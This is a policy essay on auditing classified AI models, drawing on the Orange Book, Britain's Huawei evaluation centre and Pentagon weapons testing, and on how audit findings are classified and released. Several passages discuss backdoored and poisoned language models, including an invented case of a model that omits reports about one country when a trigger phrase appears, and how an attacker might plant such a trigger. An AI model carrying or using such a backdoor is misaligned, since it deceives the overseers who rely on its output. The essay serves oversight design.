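In the late 1960s the US military wanted to put classified information on shared computers. One Air Force command, which flew mostly unclassified cargo and an occasional secret mission, hoped to handle both on mainframes that staff without clearances also used. According to *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book* (Lipner, 2015), an expert panel advised that no computer of the time could do this safely. The Defense Department spent the 1970s funding attempts to build one, then decided to grade the products that companies already sold. It opened an evaluation centre at the National Security Agency (NSA) in 1981 and in 1983 published its criteria, known as the Orange Book after the colour of the cover.

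The grades ran from D (minimal protection) through C1, C2, B1, B2 and B3 to A1. A C2 system let users control who could open their files and logged what users did. From B1 upwards, the system labelled each file with its classification and stopped programs from copying secret data to places where people with lower clearances could read it. A1 also required a formal mathematical analysis of the design.

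The government paid the evaluators, who came from its own staff and from federally funded research centres. They studied design documents, manuals and test results, which vendors produced at their own expense. Evaluators and vendors often disagreed about what the criteria meant. An early draft of the criteria had named IBM's RACF, a security add-on for mainframes, as a likely C2 product. In 1984 the evaluators gave it only a C1, apparently because it did not guarantee that a new file would be free of data left over from deleted ones. A 1988 entry in an online forum for evaluators and vendors defined "security relevant" as "anything which the evaluation community feels may be relevant to system security". Evaluators also demanded more design documents than the Orange Book required for the lower grades, so vendors hired people to write documents that their own engineers did not use.

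Lipner's yearly figures add up to 76 completed evaluations between 1984 and 1998, including repeats for new versions of a product. Only 15 were at B2 or above, the grades the programme's founders cared about most. Few customers wanted such strict systems, and Digital Equipment, then a major computer maker, cancelled its high-security product in 1990 for lack of a market.

Certificates were often soon out of date because vendors released new versions. Windows NT 4.0, which Microsoft released in August 1996, got its C2 rating in December 1999, less than three months before Windows 2000 went on sale. The evaluation centre had tried to reduce such delays by letting a trained analyst at the vendor check the changes in a new version and extend the old rating to it.

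Common Criteria, the international scheme that replaced the Orange Book at the end of the 1990s, moved most evaluation to private laboratories. The vendor pays a licensed laboratory to evaluate a particular version of its product at one of seven levels, and a government body checks the work and issues a public certificate. In the 2000s a mid-level evaluation often took a year or more and cost the vendor hundreds of thousands of dollars. Windows 2000 received its certificate in October 2002, a year after its successor, Windows XP, went on sale.

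By then independent researchers were regularly finding flaws in commercial software, and Lipner writes that evaluated products held up no better under attack than unevaluated ones. In 2014 the American branch of the scheme gave up broad evaluations of operating systems as not worth their cost, and limited itself to testing particular features.

Lipner thinks the Orange Book did more harm than good, though it may have helped to make basic access controls standard. This is partly a vendor's view, since Lipner later ran Microsoft's secure-development programme, but the poor performance under attack is hard to dismiss. The evaluators checked that security features existed and were documented, while attackers exploited programming mistakes that such checks could easily miss. A model audit could fail in the same way if it graded developers on whether they had run probes and filed a report. Planted-flaw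 tests are a better basis for a grade because they measure how often auditors find a fault.

### Britain's Huawei centre

British telephone companies bought large amounts of equipment from the Chinese company Huawei in the 2000s, and officials feared that China could use it to spy or to cut off service. In 2010 Huawei opened the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) in Banbury, Oxfordshire, to let British specialists examine its products. *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2019* (2019) explains that the centre belongs to Huawei's British subsidiary. Huawei paid the staff, but they generally needed Developed Vetting, the most thorough British clearance, and they reported their findings to the government's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and the telephone companies.

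An oversight board, set up in 2014 and led by government officials, published a yearly assessment of the centre's work. Huawei and the telephone companies had seats on the board. Outside auditors checked each year whether Huawei's headquarters was interfering with the centre.

The examiners could read the source code, and its quality alarmed them. In one version of the software for a mobile base station, they found 70 complete copies of OpenSSL, a common encryption library, in four versions, along with 304 partial copies. Fixing a newly announced flaw in OpenSSL would have meant tracking down every copy. According to Skadden's *UK Government Issues Report on Huawei* (2019), the board's 2019 report identified "serious and systematic defects" in Huawei's engineering but did not attribute them to the Chinese state. Li and Soo report in *UK chides Huawei equipment security flaws, rules out Chinese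 state* that the board could give "only limited assurance" that Britain could manage the long-term risks.

A more basic problem was that nobody could show that the source code examined in Banbury matched the software in use. Telephone equipment runs a binary, a file of processor instructions that a program called a compiler produces from source code. The examiners could in principle compile the source themselves and compare the result with the file installed in the network. But Huawei's process could produce different files from the same source, for example because compilers sometimes insert the time of day. The examiners then could not easily tell a harmless difference from a hidden function.

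Tom's Hardware's *UK Report* describes the risk that Huawei could have submitted clean code for review and installed a version with a backdoor. The same hardware could run different builds in different parts of a network, some with fixes that others lacked. The NCSC wanted every Huawei product in Britain to have a repeatable build, so that the centre could "routinely show equivalence" between source and binary, according to Capacity Media's *UK security report identifies Huawei shortcomings in network systems*. By mid-2018, a pilot on four products had produced one with a repeatable build, and no British operator had installed it.

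In 2020 the board described a flaw of "national significance" in equipment already in use and had no confidence in Huawei's plan to repair its engineering, according to Converge Digest's *UK's Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation*. A year later, when the centre had been open for more than ten years, the HCSEC Oversight Board (2021) saw progress on matching binaries to source code but no overall improvement in quality during 2020.

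The reports did not settle whether Britain would keep using Huawei's equipment. In January 2020 the government decided to let the company keep a limited role in 5G networks. In July, after American sanctions cut Huawei off from much of its chip supply, the government reversed that decision and ordered operators to remove the company's equipment from those networks by the end of 2027. The NCSC said it could no longer be confident about equipment built with replacement chips. Officials had learned a good deal about Huawei's past products from ten years of access to its source code, but much less about its future ones.

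The software blog post *The 2019 Huawei cyber security evaluation report* (The Shape of Code, 2019) raised a different worry, that the centre's real purpose might be to find flaws British intelligence could use for spying. Its only evidence was the unusually high clearances. But an intelligence agency has a reason to keep a useful flaw to itself, and the NSA would have the same reason if it audited a model that foreign governments also used.

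### Source-code viewing by governments

Few software companies would pay for a centre just to satisfy one country, but some let government engineers read their source code in a supervised room. Microsoft started such a programme in 2003 and later opened viewing centres in the United States, Europe, Asia and Latin America. The company usually provides the room and computers, and the government pays its own engineers. The engineers sign nondisclosure agreements, so the public rarely learns what they examined or concluded.

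An engineer in such a room can check how a product encrypts data, or whether a suspected function exists, but cannot read all the code. At 200 lines an hour, a fairly careful pace, a product with 50 million lines would take 250,000 hours, or about 125 working years. Readers also miss mistakes in the code they do read. The Heartbleed flaw in OpenSSL, which let attackers read passwords and keys from a server's memory, was in public source code for two years before anyone reported it in 2014.

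Critics also object that visitors to a viewing room see only what the company chooses to show them. Unless they can compile the code and compare the result with the product on sale, they have the same problem as the staff in Banbury. Even if the two match, the visitors must trust the compiler. Ken Thompson, a co-creator of the Unix operating system, showed in 1984 that a doctored compiler could insert a backdoor that appeared in neither the program's source code nor the compiler's own.

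The Russian antivirus company Kaspersky offered its code for inspection in 2017, when American officials said it was exposed to pressure from Moscow, and opened a viewing centre in Zurich the next year. The United States removed its products from government computers anyway, and in 2024 banned their sale. Antivirus software has deep access to a computer and updates constantly, so finding nothing wrong in one version would not rule out a malicious update later. The judges who ruled against Anthropic in September had a similar worry about future versions of Claude.

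Reviewing source code can also help the reviewers attack the product. In 2017 Hewlett Packard Enterprise confirmed that it had let a Russian contractor review the code of ArcSight, which the Pentagon used to detect intrusions on its networks. The company said that it had supervised the review closely and that no code had left the premises, but a reviewer could still have remembered a flaw. Congress responded in 2018 by requiring Pentagon suppliers to disclose such reviews.

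### The Pentagon's independent test office

The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) heads a Pentagon office that judges whether weapons work in realistic combat conditions. Congress created the office in 1983, after scandals that included M16 rifles jamming in Vietnam. Under the U.S. Code, a president who removes the director must tell both houses of Congress why. The director can take concerns to the defense secretary without any other official's approval.

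The armed services run most of the tests. DOT&E can send observers, and the services must give it access to records, data and simulations, according to PolicyRisk's *Title 10, §139*. The director reports to Congress every year and must submit an unclassified version at the same time if the report is classified. Congress can therefore read a classified assessment of a weapon while the public reads an unclassified one, which makes the office a useful precedent for reporting on classified AI models.

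The Pentagon funds its testing office and has also cut the office's staff. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered a reduction to 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader, as Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025) reports. Hegseth said an internal review had found redundant functions that slowed the delivery of weapons, and he expected to save $300 million a year. The office previously had 126 authorised civilian posts, 106 of them filled, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026).

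*Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), by Congress's audit office, GAO, examined the results of the order. The number of programmes under DOT&E's oversight fell from 265 in fiscal year 2024 to 173 in 2025, and remaining staff took on programmes in unfamiliar fields. The order also stopped the work of the contractor that managed the office's test data, and staff lost access to the data for about two months. They also had fewer secure rooms for classified work. GAO warns that faults may now go unrecorded, but this warning relies heavily on interviews with these staff and concerns a risk rather than known cases. Some posts have since returned. GAO's breakdown by department, which starts from a lower total of 89 posts, shows 30 in June 2025 and 45 in January 2026.

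DOT&E sent its latest annual report to Congress in March 2026 and posted it online. On 30 July, the office removed the links to 25 years of these reports, according to POGO, a watchdog group in Washington. The Pentagon said adversaries could use AI to combine scattered unclassified facts into detailed profiles of American weaknesses. It said the reports were now on a network for authorised staff, according to Responsible Statecraft's *Why would the Pentagon want to hide weapons testing results?* But many of the files were still on the public website in mid-August for anyone who knew the address, and POGO collected links to them.

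Two Democrats, Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross, wrote to Hegseth on 12 August to demand the reports' return. Their letter (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2026) points out that the law requires a version without distribution restrictions. Hegseth's department has also proposed cutting the office's budget by two-thirds for fiscal year 2027. Congress had already ordered the secretary to request enough money for the office to carry out its legal duties.

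DOT&E has rules for testing AI in *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024). The manual directs testers to withhold one set of test data from the developers, evaluate the model together with the system around it, and consider the effects of compressing the model to run on other hardware. It also lists interpretability, the degree to which people can understand the model's decisions, among the qualities to evaluate. But the manual expressly excludes generative AI and reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, until test methods mature. Its procedures therefore do not cover the chatbots on the Pentagon's classified networks, which are generative AI.

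DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) lists AI among the technologies that will require new test facilities and expertise. There is no public sign that the office's staff have examined the internals of a large language model, and the office is so understaffed that it would struggle to start.

### Applying the lessons to model audits

| Case | What examiners could see | Who paid them | What the public saw | What followed |
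|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orange Book | Design documents, manuals, test results | The government | A grade for each product | Common Criteria replaced it |
| Huawei centre | Source code and products | Huawei | A yearly report with an overall judgement | Britain ordered Huawei out of its 5G networks, mainly because of sanctions |
| Source-code viewing | Source code, in a supervised room | Usually their own governments | Usually nothing | Varied; Kaspersky's offer did not prevent a ban |
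| Pentagon test office | Test data and records, including classified ones | The Pentagon | Yearly unclassified reports, until July 2026 | Staff cuts and removal of the reports |

Auditors should insist on examining the version in use. This is easier with a model's weights than it was with Huawei's binaries, because the weights are the file that runs and don't need to be compiled. But the software around the model is ordinary code with the usual build problems, so an agency should require repeatable builds for it before the audit starts.

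Auditors need to repeat the audit when a model changes. If major models come out about every 110 days, a certificate that arrived 40 months after release, as the one for Windows NT 4.0 did, would be some eleven releases out of date. A full audit of every update would probably cost too much. Auditors could instead run their fixed probes on each update and compare the model before and after, and do the open-ended search only on new models and on updates that give odd results.

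Under the Orange Book, a vendor's analyst checked small changes to software, but this is a risky precedent for model updates. A reviewer can list and read the lines that changed in a program, whereas fine-tuning can shift most of a model's weights slightly. The size of the shift is a poor guide to the danger, since a few hundred poisoned documents can plant a backdoor. For the same reason, auditors should not let the developer's description of an update determine how closely they examine it.

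Huawei paid for the examiners at the Huawei centre, yet they produced some of the harshest public criticism that any government has made of a company's engineering. This complicates the usual advice to fund examiners at arm's length. Huawei could not stop the oversight board from publishing, and it might have lost its British customers if the centre had closed, which seems to have protected the examiners. No vendor paid the Pentagon's testing office, DOT&E, but its own department cut it by about three-quarters. DOT&E was legally independent but depended on a defense secretary who wanted weapons sooner.

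Congress currently requires that the Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) get "sufficient" funds, which lets the secretary of defense decide how much is sufficient. If Congress funded model audits, it should therefore set a fixed budget for several years and a minimum number of staff.

Finally, the auditors should **publish a standing judgement**. By using the phrase "limited assurance", the board told the public and Parliament how the examiners saw the risk without revealing a flaw that an attacker could use. Because the board reported every year, readers could see when its view changed. An auditor of a classified model could publish a similar sentence each year, along with the date of the last full audit. DOT&E's experience suggests that a legal duty to publish is not enough if the agency holds the only official copies. A library or a congressional office should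 receive each statement on the day it comes out.

### Why weights are harder to examine than code

Because source code is readable, the staff in Banbury could search for each call to a function known to be unsafe, count the calls and send Huawei a list of lines to fix. An auditor can't examine a model's weights this way, because a single weight has no meaning of its own and a backdoor may depend on thousands of them together. Sparse autoencoders break a model's activations into features that are easier to interpret, but an auditor can't be sure that the features cover everything the model does.

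Code can also have a specification, a description of what each part should do. An Orange Book evaluator could read that a new file must contain no leftover data, find the code that creates files, and check that it erased the space first. Developers publish descriptions of how their models should behave, such as Anthropic's constitution for Claude. But no section of the weights implements a rule like "do not deceive the user", so an auditor can only test whether the model follows it.

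Large models have no practical equivalent of the check that Huawei found so difficult. To confirm that a set of weights came from the declared training data, auditors would have to repeat the training and get the same file. That could cost as much as the original training, and it would probably fail even if everyone were honest. According to the Pentagon's AI manual, repeated training on the same data can produce different models, partly because training involves random choices. Developers can record those choices, but large groups of chips may still add numbers in a different order each time, and the tiny rounding differences grow. A matching fingerprint can prove that two copies of a model are identical, but not that the developer trained the model on the declared data.

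Repairs to a model are also harder to confirm than repairs to source code. When Huawei's engineers replaced an unsafe function, the examiners could check the change by reading the code. A developer who tries to train a backdoor out of a model may only have stopped it from responding to the one trigger that the auditors found. The auditors would have to search again with different triggers, and a clean result would still be a statistical estimate. They could make that estimate more useful by reporting how many planted flaws they had found and missed in similar models.

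## Classifying, dividing and releasing the findings

When auditors find a fault in a classified model, officials have to decide how highly to classify the finding and who may see it. Their decision can determine whether anyone repairs the fault. A filter on the audit machine can limit how many bytes leave, but someone who understands the finding still has to judge what an enemy could do with it.

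### How a finding gets its classification

The main American rules come from President Barack Obama's *Executive Order 13526* (2009), published by the Information Security Oversight Office, the National Archives body that oversees the classification system. The order still appears to be in force. The office filed its *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report to the President of the United States* (2025) under it, the Congressional Research Service described it in December 2025 as agencies' guidance on classification, and the Knight First Amendment Institute's *It's Past Time to Fix Overclassification. Here's Where to Start* treated it as current in September 2026. A president can replace it without Congress's approval.

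A designated official can make an original decision to classify information only if it belongs to the government, comes from work done by or for the government, or is under the government's control. The information must also fall into a listed category, and the official must be able to identify or describe the damage that disclosure could do. One category is "vulnerabilities or capabilities of systems", which would cover most faults in a military model. An official who has significant doubt about the need for secrecy is supposed to leave the information unclassified.

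The ownership condition has an odd effect on audits. If a university team finds a backdoor in an open model with its own money, the government generally can't classify the discovery under this order. If an agency hires the same team to do the same work, it can. (Nuclear weapons data, which are secret from the start, are an exception.)

Auditors would rarely need an original classification decision. They would mostly use derivative classification, which means carrying forward existing markings or following a guide that lists a programme's secret facts and the level of each. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute, agencies reported 58,501 original decisions and 49 million derivative ones in 2017, the last year with government-wide figures. With about 840 derivative decisions for each original one, the official who approves the guide decides most cases in advance.

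A classification guide for a communications system is unlikely to mention steering vectors or feature labels, so the agency should write a separate one for the audit before work starts. That guide might, for instance, leave the names of general methods unclassified and classify any working trigger at the same level as the system it affects. If auditors find something that no guide covers, they must protect it and send it to the responsible agency, which has 30 days to decide whether to classify it. The Pentagon also wants new models in use within 30 days, so analysts could be relying on a model before officials have decided who may know about its fault.

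The report's writers then mark each portion, usually a paragraph, with its own level, such as (U) for unclassified or (TS) for top secret. If only a small part is classified, they should put it in a separate addendum so that the rest can circulate. Classification normally lasts ten years, or up to 25 if the official thinks it necessary. The official can choose an event instead of a date to end it. For a model, a sensible event would be the retirement of the last version that still has the fault.

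The order forbids officials to classify information in order to conceal lawbreaking, inefficiency or administrative error, to prevent embarrassment, or to restrain competition. An agency that fielded a model without testing it could not lawfully classify that fact just to spare its managers embarrassment. But an embarrassing fault is usually also a vulnerability, which gives the official a permitted reason to classify it. Marking each paragraph separately limits how much that reason covers, because the official must be able to describe the damage from disclosing that nobody tested the model, as well as the damage from disclosing the trigger phrase.

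### Harmless facts that become secret together

Under the order, officials may classify a collection of unclassified facts if together they reveal an association that none of them reveals alone and that itself meets the standards for classification. For example, a contract notice might name the model that a military office uses to sort its mail. An academic paper might report that this model ignores any message containing a certain string of characters, and the audit summary might add that the military's fine-tuning left all previously published faults in place. Each statement looks harmless alone, but together they show how to hide a message from that office.

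The reviewer of the audit summary would catch this only if they knew about both the notice and the paper. The number of combinations to check also grows quickly with each release. Twenty released facts about a model form 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three. A reviewer could at least keep a running list of everything public about the model and check each proposed sentence against it.

Princeton CITP's *AI "Born Secret"?* describes an extreme case of harmless facts becoming sensitive when combined. In 1976 John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate, designed a nuclear weapon on paper using only public information, and the government classified his work. But the combination rule is easy to abuse, because almost any fact could help someone who already has the right other facts. An auditor who disagrees with a reviewer should ask exactly which association the combined facts reveal.

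### Why a finding can be more sensitive than the model

A written description of a backdoor is close to a set of instructions for using it, at least until the developer repairs the model. The trigger may be only ten words long, and an attacker who learns it can use it immediately, whereas someone who steals the model's weights has to move a file of perhaps 130 gigabytes and then find a use for it. The attacker also doesn't need access to the secret network. If an intelligence model reads foreign newspapers, an attacker can put the trigger in an article and wait for the agency to collect it.

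A probe for weapons knowledge is sensitive in a different way, because its scores reflect what its makers consider dangerous. Someone with the probe and a copy of the model could generate thousands of technical passages, score them and keep those that score highest. These would indicate which materials or designs worry the government most. Low scores on dangerous passages might also reveal subjects that the government had overlooked. The government's classified test of models' cyber abilities, which Tech Policy Press describes, may be secret for a similar reason.

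### An invented case: the missing reports

The following case is invented. For 14 months, an intelligence agency has used a commercial language model that it tuned to read incoming reports and write a daily summary for analysts. Cleared auditors find that the model leaves out reports about one country when a stock phrase from marine insurance appears in the day's batch. They test it on 400 old reports about that country. The summaries cover 92% of the reports when the phrase is absent and 7% when it is present, while coverage of other countries stays the same. The untuned model behaves the same way, so the developer's other customers have the fault too.

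| Audience | What the agency would tell them | What it would leave out |
|---|---|---|
| People in the compartment | The phrase, the country, all test results, and a list of reports that the model dropped, so that analysts can read them now | Nothing |
| The developer's uncleared engineers | The commercial model can omit documents on one subject from a summary when an unrelated phrase is present. The fault predates the government's tuning. | The phrase, the country and the agency's name |
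| Other users of the base model | Do not rely on this version to select or summarise documents without a second check. The developer is working on a repair. | The phrase, the country and how the fault came to light |
| The intelligence committees of Congress | In closed session: the country, the 14 months, the number of missed reports, the decisions that relied on the summaries, and who approved the model | The phrase and the text of the reports |
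| The public | An audit found a serious fault that made a government model's summaries incomplete. The agency has stopped using the model for this work and is checking past summaries. | Nearly everything else, until the secrecy expires |

The engineers' version is true but almost useless, because they would have to search an enormous training set for documents linking an unknown phrase to an unknown subject. If the agency gave them the phrase but kept the country secret, they could use the commercial weights to identify the country. They could write 20 short reports about each of about 200 countries, run every report with and without the phrase, and look for the country whose reports disappear. That is 8,000 short runs, which a company with its own data centre could finish in an afternoon. Marking paragraphs separately works for documents because a reader usually can't work out one paragraph's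 contents from another, but here the engineers could do so by running the model.

The agency would do better to brief a few engineers who already have clearances and let them use the phrase to find the poisoned training data. Even then, every customer would receive the repaired model, and someone with both versions could compare them and perhaps work out what had changed. Attackers already study repairs to ordinary software this way. The developer should therefore get customers to install the new version quickly and withhold the details until most of them have done so.

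The developer could warn other users without naming the agency. But whoever planted the backdoor would read the warning too and realise that someone had found it. The agency might prefer to stay silent and watch for the phrase to identify the attacker. That would be a legitimate intelligence reason for secrecy, but a foreign ministry or news service using the same commercial model would keep missing reports. Someone outside the agency should decide how long the silence can last.

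Congress would need the details about harm and responsibility more than the phrase. Intelligence agencies have a legal duty to keep the two intelligence committees informed, including about significant failures. Members can then reveal some of what they learn in a single sentence. At a Senate hearing in June 2026, Senator Mark Warner said that an AI tool had broken into "almost all of our classified systems, not in weeks but in hours", and attributed the claim to the head of the National Security Agency (NSA). The Associated Press article *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026) reports that a US official later confirmed that the model had found vulnerabilities, while the NSA declined to comment. The public learned roughly how bad the problem was but not what the particular flaws were, and could not check the claim.

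A developer might find it harder to help Congress. Wakeman (2026) reports in *White House sets limits on contractors' contacts with Congress* that a new presidential order requires contractors to report congressional requests and withhold what the administration considers privileged, or risk losing their contracts. The committees might then have to rely on the agency's account of when the developer first heard about the missing reports.

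The agency would probably also want to keep the 14 months out of the public version. It could argue that an attacker could use the exact dates to work out which reports had gone unread. That seems a reasonable argument for withholding the dates, but not for withholding the fact that nobody had tested the model for this fault before using it. Even an unclassified sentence might not reach the public. In 2026 the Pentagon proposed a law that would let the defense secretary withhold "controlled unclassified information" from public-access requests, according to CBS News' *Pentagon proposes new secrecy power to withhold unclassified records from public-access laws*.

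### What crossed the boundary in the nuclear-risk classifier

In August 2025, Anthropic and the NNSA, the American nuclear weapons agency, announced a classifier that flags conversations in which a user of Claude may be seeking help with nuclear weapons. With it, they have already put a secret judgement into a form that can be used outside classified settings. The classifier sorts text rather than inspecting the model's internals, so building it was not an interpretability audit.

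Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) reports that the partnership had spent over a year looking for ways to deploy Claude safely in top-secret environments. According to Anthropic, NNSA staff tested Claude for a year in a secure environment, then wrote a list of indicators that separate possible weapons work from discussion of nuclear energy, medicine or policy. They wrote the list at a classification level that let them share it with the company, whose staff used it to build the classifier.

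Testing was harder because the NNSA could not share classified material and Anthropic did not want to share its users' conversations. Anthropic instead took example prompts from the NNSA and generated artificial ones, more than 300 in all, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. It ran them through the classifier and sent the results to the NNSA, which checked the labels and suggested changes, and they repeated this several times. The NNSA therefore gave Anthropic indicators, examples and corrections, and the only conversations it received were artificial.

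In preliminary tests the classifier caught 94.8% of the concerning prompts, flagged none of the harmless ones, and labeled 96.2% of all prompts correctly. The missed 5.2% of concerning prompts therefore made up 3.8% of the whole set, so about 73% of the prompts were concerning (3.8 ÷ 5.2 ≈ 0.73). If there were 300 prompts, only about 80 were harmless, and flagging none of 80 is consistent, at the 95% confidence level, with a false-alarm rate as high as 3.6%. Most real conversations about nuclear subjects are innocent, and even a 1% rate would produce 100 false alarms for every 10,000 innocent conversations.

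Anthropic ran the classifier on part of Claude's real traffic, where it wrongly flagged people discussing Middle East news about nuclear weapons. A second tool, which summarises several flagged conversations together, identified these as harmless. The classifier also flagged Anthropic's own testers, who did not know it was running. That is encouraging, but testers write deliberately suspicious prompts, and Anthropic gave no detection rate for real users.

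Heidy Khlaaf, the chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, has called Anthropic's promise that Claude won't help build a bomb "security theater". According to the AI Now Institute's summary of Gault's (2025) article *Anthropic Has a Plan*, she argues that the classifier is pointless if Claude never had nuclear secrets. Phillips's student design is a fair counterexample, since it used only public facts. But outsiders cannot see why the NNSA chose the indicators, so they can't tell whether the classifier detects the right things.

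The NNSA could share its judgement because a dangerous subject has many possible examples, and artificial prompts can stand in for the secret ones. The invented backdoor responds to one phrase, so an artificial substitute would not trigger it and the engineers would have nothing to reproduce. Sharing findings this way would therefore work much better for an audit that found a model too willing to discuss some subject than for one that found a backdoor.

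### What no single compartment can see

Compartments also prevent auditors from noticing that the same fault has appeared elsewhere. Suppose four teams audit copies of one model in four compartments, and each sees an odd result that a sound model would produce 5% of the time. Each team could reasonably attribute its result to chance. Someone who knew about all four results would see that, if the tests were independent, a sound model would produce all of them only once in 160,000 times.

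That person would also need the clean results, because an agency that collected only alarming findings would keep seeing patterns that did not exist. If forty teams had run the test and four had seen something odd, the four reports would be weak evidence of a shared fault, since chance alone would produce at least that many about one time in seven.

To help find faults that appear in more than one compartment, an agency could set up a **cross-compartment reader**, a small office with access to every compartment that uses a version of the same base model. Each audit team would send it a short form with the model's fingerprint, the tests, the number of runs, the results and a general description of any fault. The reader would not normally need the secret texts. If two forms were similar, it could get permission for the teams to meet and then tell them to compare findings.

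The Knight First Amendment Institute's reform proposals don't include such an office, and nobody appears to have published a plan for one in AI audits. Program managers would reasonably object that it creates a single target for spies, because the collected forms would probably be more sensitive than any one of them alone. The agency could reduce the danger by keeping trigger phrases off the forms and destroying forms about models no longer in use. A reader who saw only the forms would still miss some connections, but no more than the separate teams miss now.

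### Deadlines and appeals

Reviews of secret records can last for decades. The Public Interest Declassification Board's *Annual Report to Congress for Calendar Year 2025* (2026) recommends releasing two sets of records from the commission that investigated the attacks of 11 September 2001, which were still classified more than twenty years later against the commission's stated wishes. An audit finding could lose most of its value within months, once the developer replaces the model.

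Agencies have up to 30 days to decide whether new information is classified, which is too long for a warning that other users need. An agency could promise to decide on warnings within three days, on a version for engineers within two weeks, and on a public summary within three months. It would also need a fallback for missed deadlines, because a contract can't declassify anything by itself. Before the audit, officials could approve a few unclassified sentences with blanks for details such as the number of serious faults and the date of the last full audit. The auditors could then fill in the blanks and release the sentences without another review, provided the options approved for each blank were broad enough not to identify a fault.

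Auditors who think a finding is wrongly classified can challenge it. Under Executive Order 13526, agencies must encourage such challenges, provide an impartial reviewer and protect challengers from retaliation. Challengers can appeal to the Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel. The order's implementing rules give an agency 60 days to respond initially, and if it hasn't responded within 120 days, the challenger can go to the panel. Major models come out roughly every 110 days, so the developer may have released a successor by then.

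Only people authorised to hold the information can challenge its classification, which excludes uncleared engineers and the public. This right does not cover documents that auditors must submit for prepublication review, so an auditor whose research paper is held up in that review needs another way to seek its release. Members of Congress can ask the Public Interest Declassification Board to review particular records, and members of both chambers have done so, but the board can only make recommendations to the president.

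The Knight First Amendment Institute suggests paying rewards to staff who win good-faith challenges to classification and imposing financial penalties on leaders of agencies that habitually overclassify. Rewards could encourage cleared auditors to challenge the classification of audit findings, which now risks annoying a client for no personal gain. Penalties might make officials release too much, unless someone also counted harmful disclosures.

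The president can bypass these procedures. In July 2026 President Trump said that his appointee Bill Pulte could declassify "whatever" he wanted (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Trump says Pulte can declassify 'whatever' he wants*). A former official warned that careless releases could expose cyber exploits or get people killed. A president could also publish an audit to discredit a supplier, and so reveal a trigger that still worked. This is another reason the auditors should keep the trigger in a separate addendum to their report.

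### AI in classification decisions

The Pentagon's trial of AI in classification, which began with an order on 5 October 2026, might shorten the waits. Lawrence reports that the department has six months to begin using the Air Force's Automated Classification Management Environment (ACME) on a small scale. The department has a paper backlog of about 140 million pages. The Public Interest Declassification Board discussed a briefing on ACME on 10 November (brogers, 2026, *PIDB Executive Session Held on November 10, 2026*), but published no assessment of it.

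A tool like this could help auditors find the right entry in a classification guide. According to the Public Interest Declassification Board, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency has already put its combined guide into a searchable online system for its staff. Software could also check whether a proposed sentence would be dangerous in combination with any of thousands of earlier releases, which no human reviewer has time to do.

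ACME would probably be less reliable on the findings themselves. A label such as "ignores messages with unusual formatting" contains no secret name or number, and the software would have few past decisions about AI faults to follow. Josh Wallin, the think-tank researcher who warned about piecing fragments together, told Lawrence that an AI system could also misclassify information faster than people do. Executive Order 13526 allows only authorised officials to make original classification decisions, so an official would still be responsible for ACME's mistakes.

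To catch combinations across compartments, ACME would need access to material from all of them, which would make it as sensitive as a human who reads across compartments. It would also need its own audit. The Pentagon did not immediately say which AI models the trial would use. If one came from a company whose model was under audit, that company's product could influence how widely findings about the audited model's faults were shared. The agency should give those findings to a human reviewer and keep them out of ACME until the audit is over.

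## What people without clearance can check

People without clearance cannot inspect the models in secure facilities, so they depend on what officials publish about them. American officials have published less since June 2026. On 2 June, President Trump signed *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026), which gave the National Security Agency (NSA) and other agencies 60 days to develop a classified test of AI models' "advanced cyber capabilities". The NSA's director decides which models count as "covered frontier models". The order does not create a compulsory licence, but developers can volunteer to show such a model to the government for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners.

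A week later the Wall Street Journal reported, citing unnamed sources, that officials had told CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, to pause its public reports on models while agencies carried out the order. According to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, the centre would keep testing models and working with other agencies. The reported reason was fear that people could use models such as Anthropic's Mythos for cyberattacks or biological weapons. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* argues reasonably for some secrecy, since a detailed public test of hacking skill would help attackers compare and improve their own tools.

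That argument applies to the test questions, but it does not explain why the White House has also withheld the framework that sets the terms for companies. In August an official told Axios that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone" (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reports that only participating companies would see the details, which left researchers and allied governments guessing. The advocacy group Protect Democracy sued for the text on 1 September, and on 30 October the government refused to release any of the 30 records it had found. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) reports that one of them is the seven-page framework, and that the government claims three exemptions for it, including Exemption 1, which covers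 classified information. That claim is hard to reconcile with the official's August remark, which implied that the framework was unclassified.

Politicians of both parties have objected. Republican Senator Ted Budd argued that open findings help American companies build better models and tests, and asked the White House to let CAISI publish "to the extent possible", according to his office's release, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026). Five Democratic senators complained of opaque, case-by-case decisions in a letter described in *Gillibrand, Schiff, And Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026). Democratic Representative Ro Khanna asked the commerce secretary why officials had blocked CAISI's reports and removed two of its leaders, according to *Khanna Raises Alarm Over Center for AI Standards and Innovation*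 (2026), from the Democrats on the House Select Committee on the CCP.

Outside critics have focused on the NSA's power. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that nobody outside the agency can catch its errors, because it both helps set the standard and decides which models meet it. Christopher Koopman of the Abundance Institute points out in Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* that a company cannot refuse the label even if it declines to join the programme.

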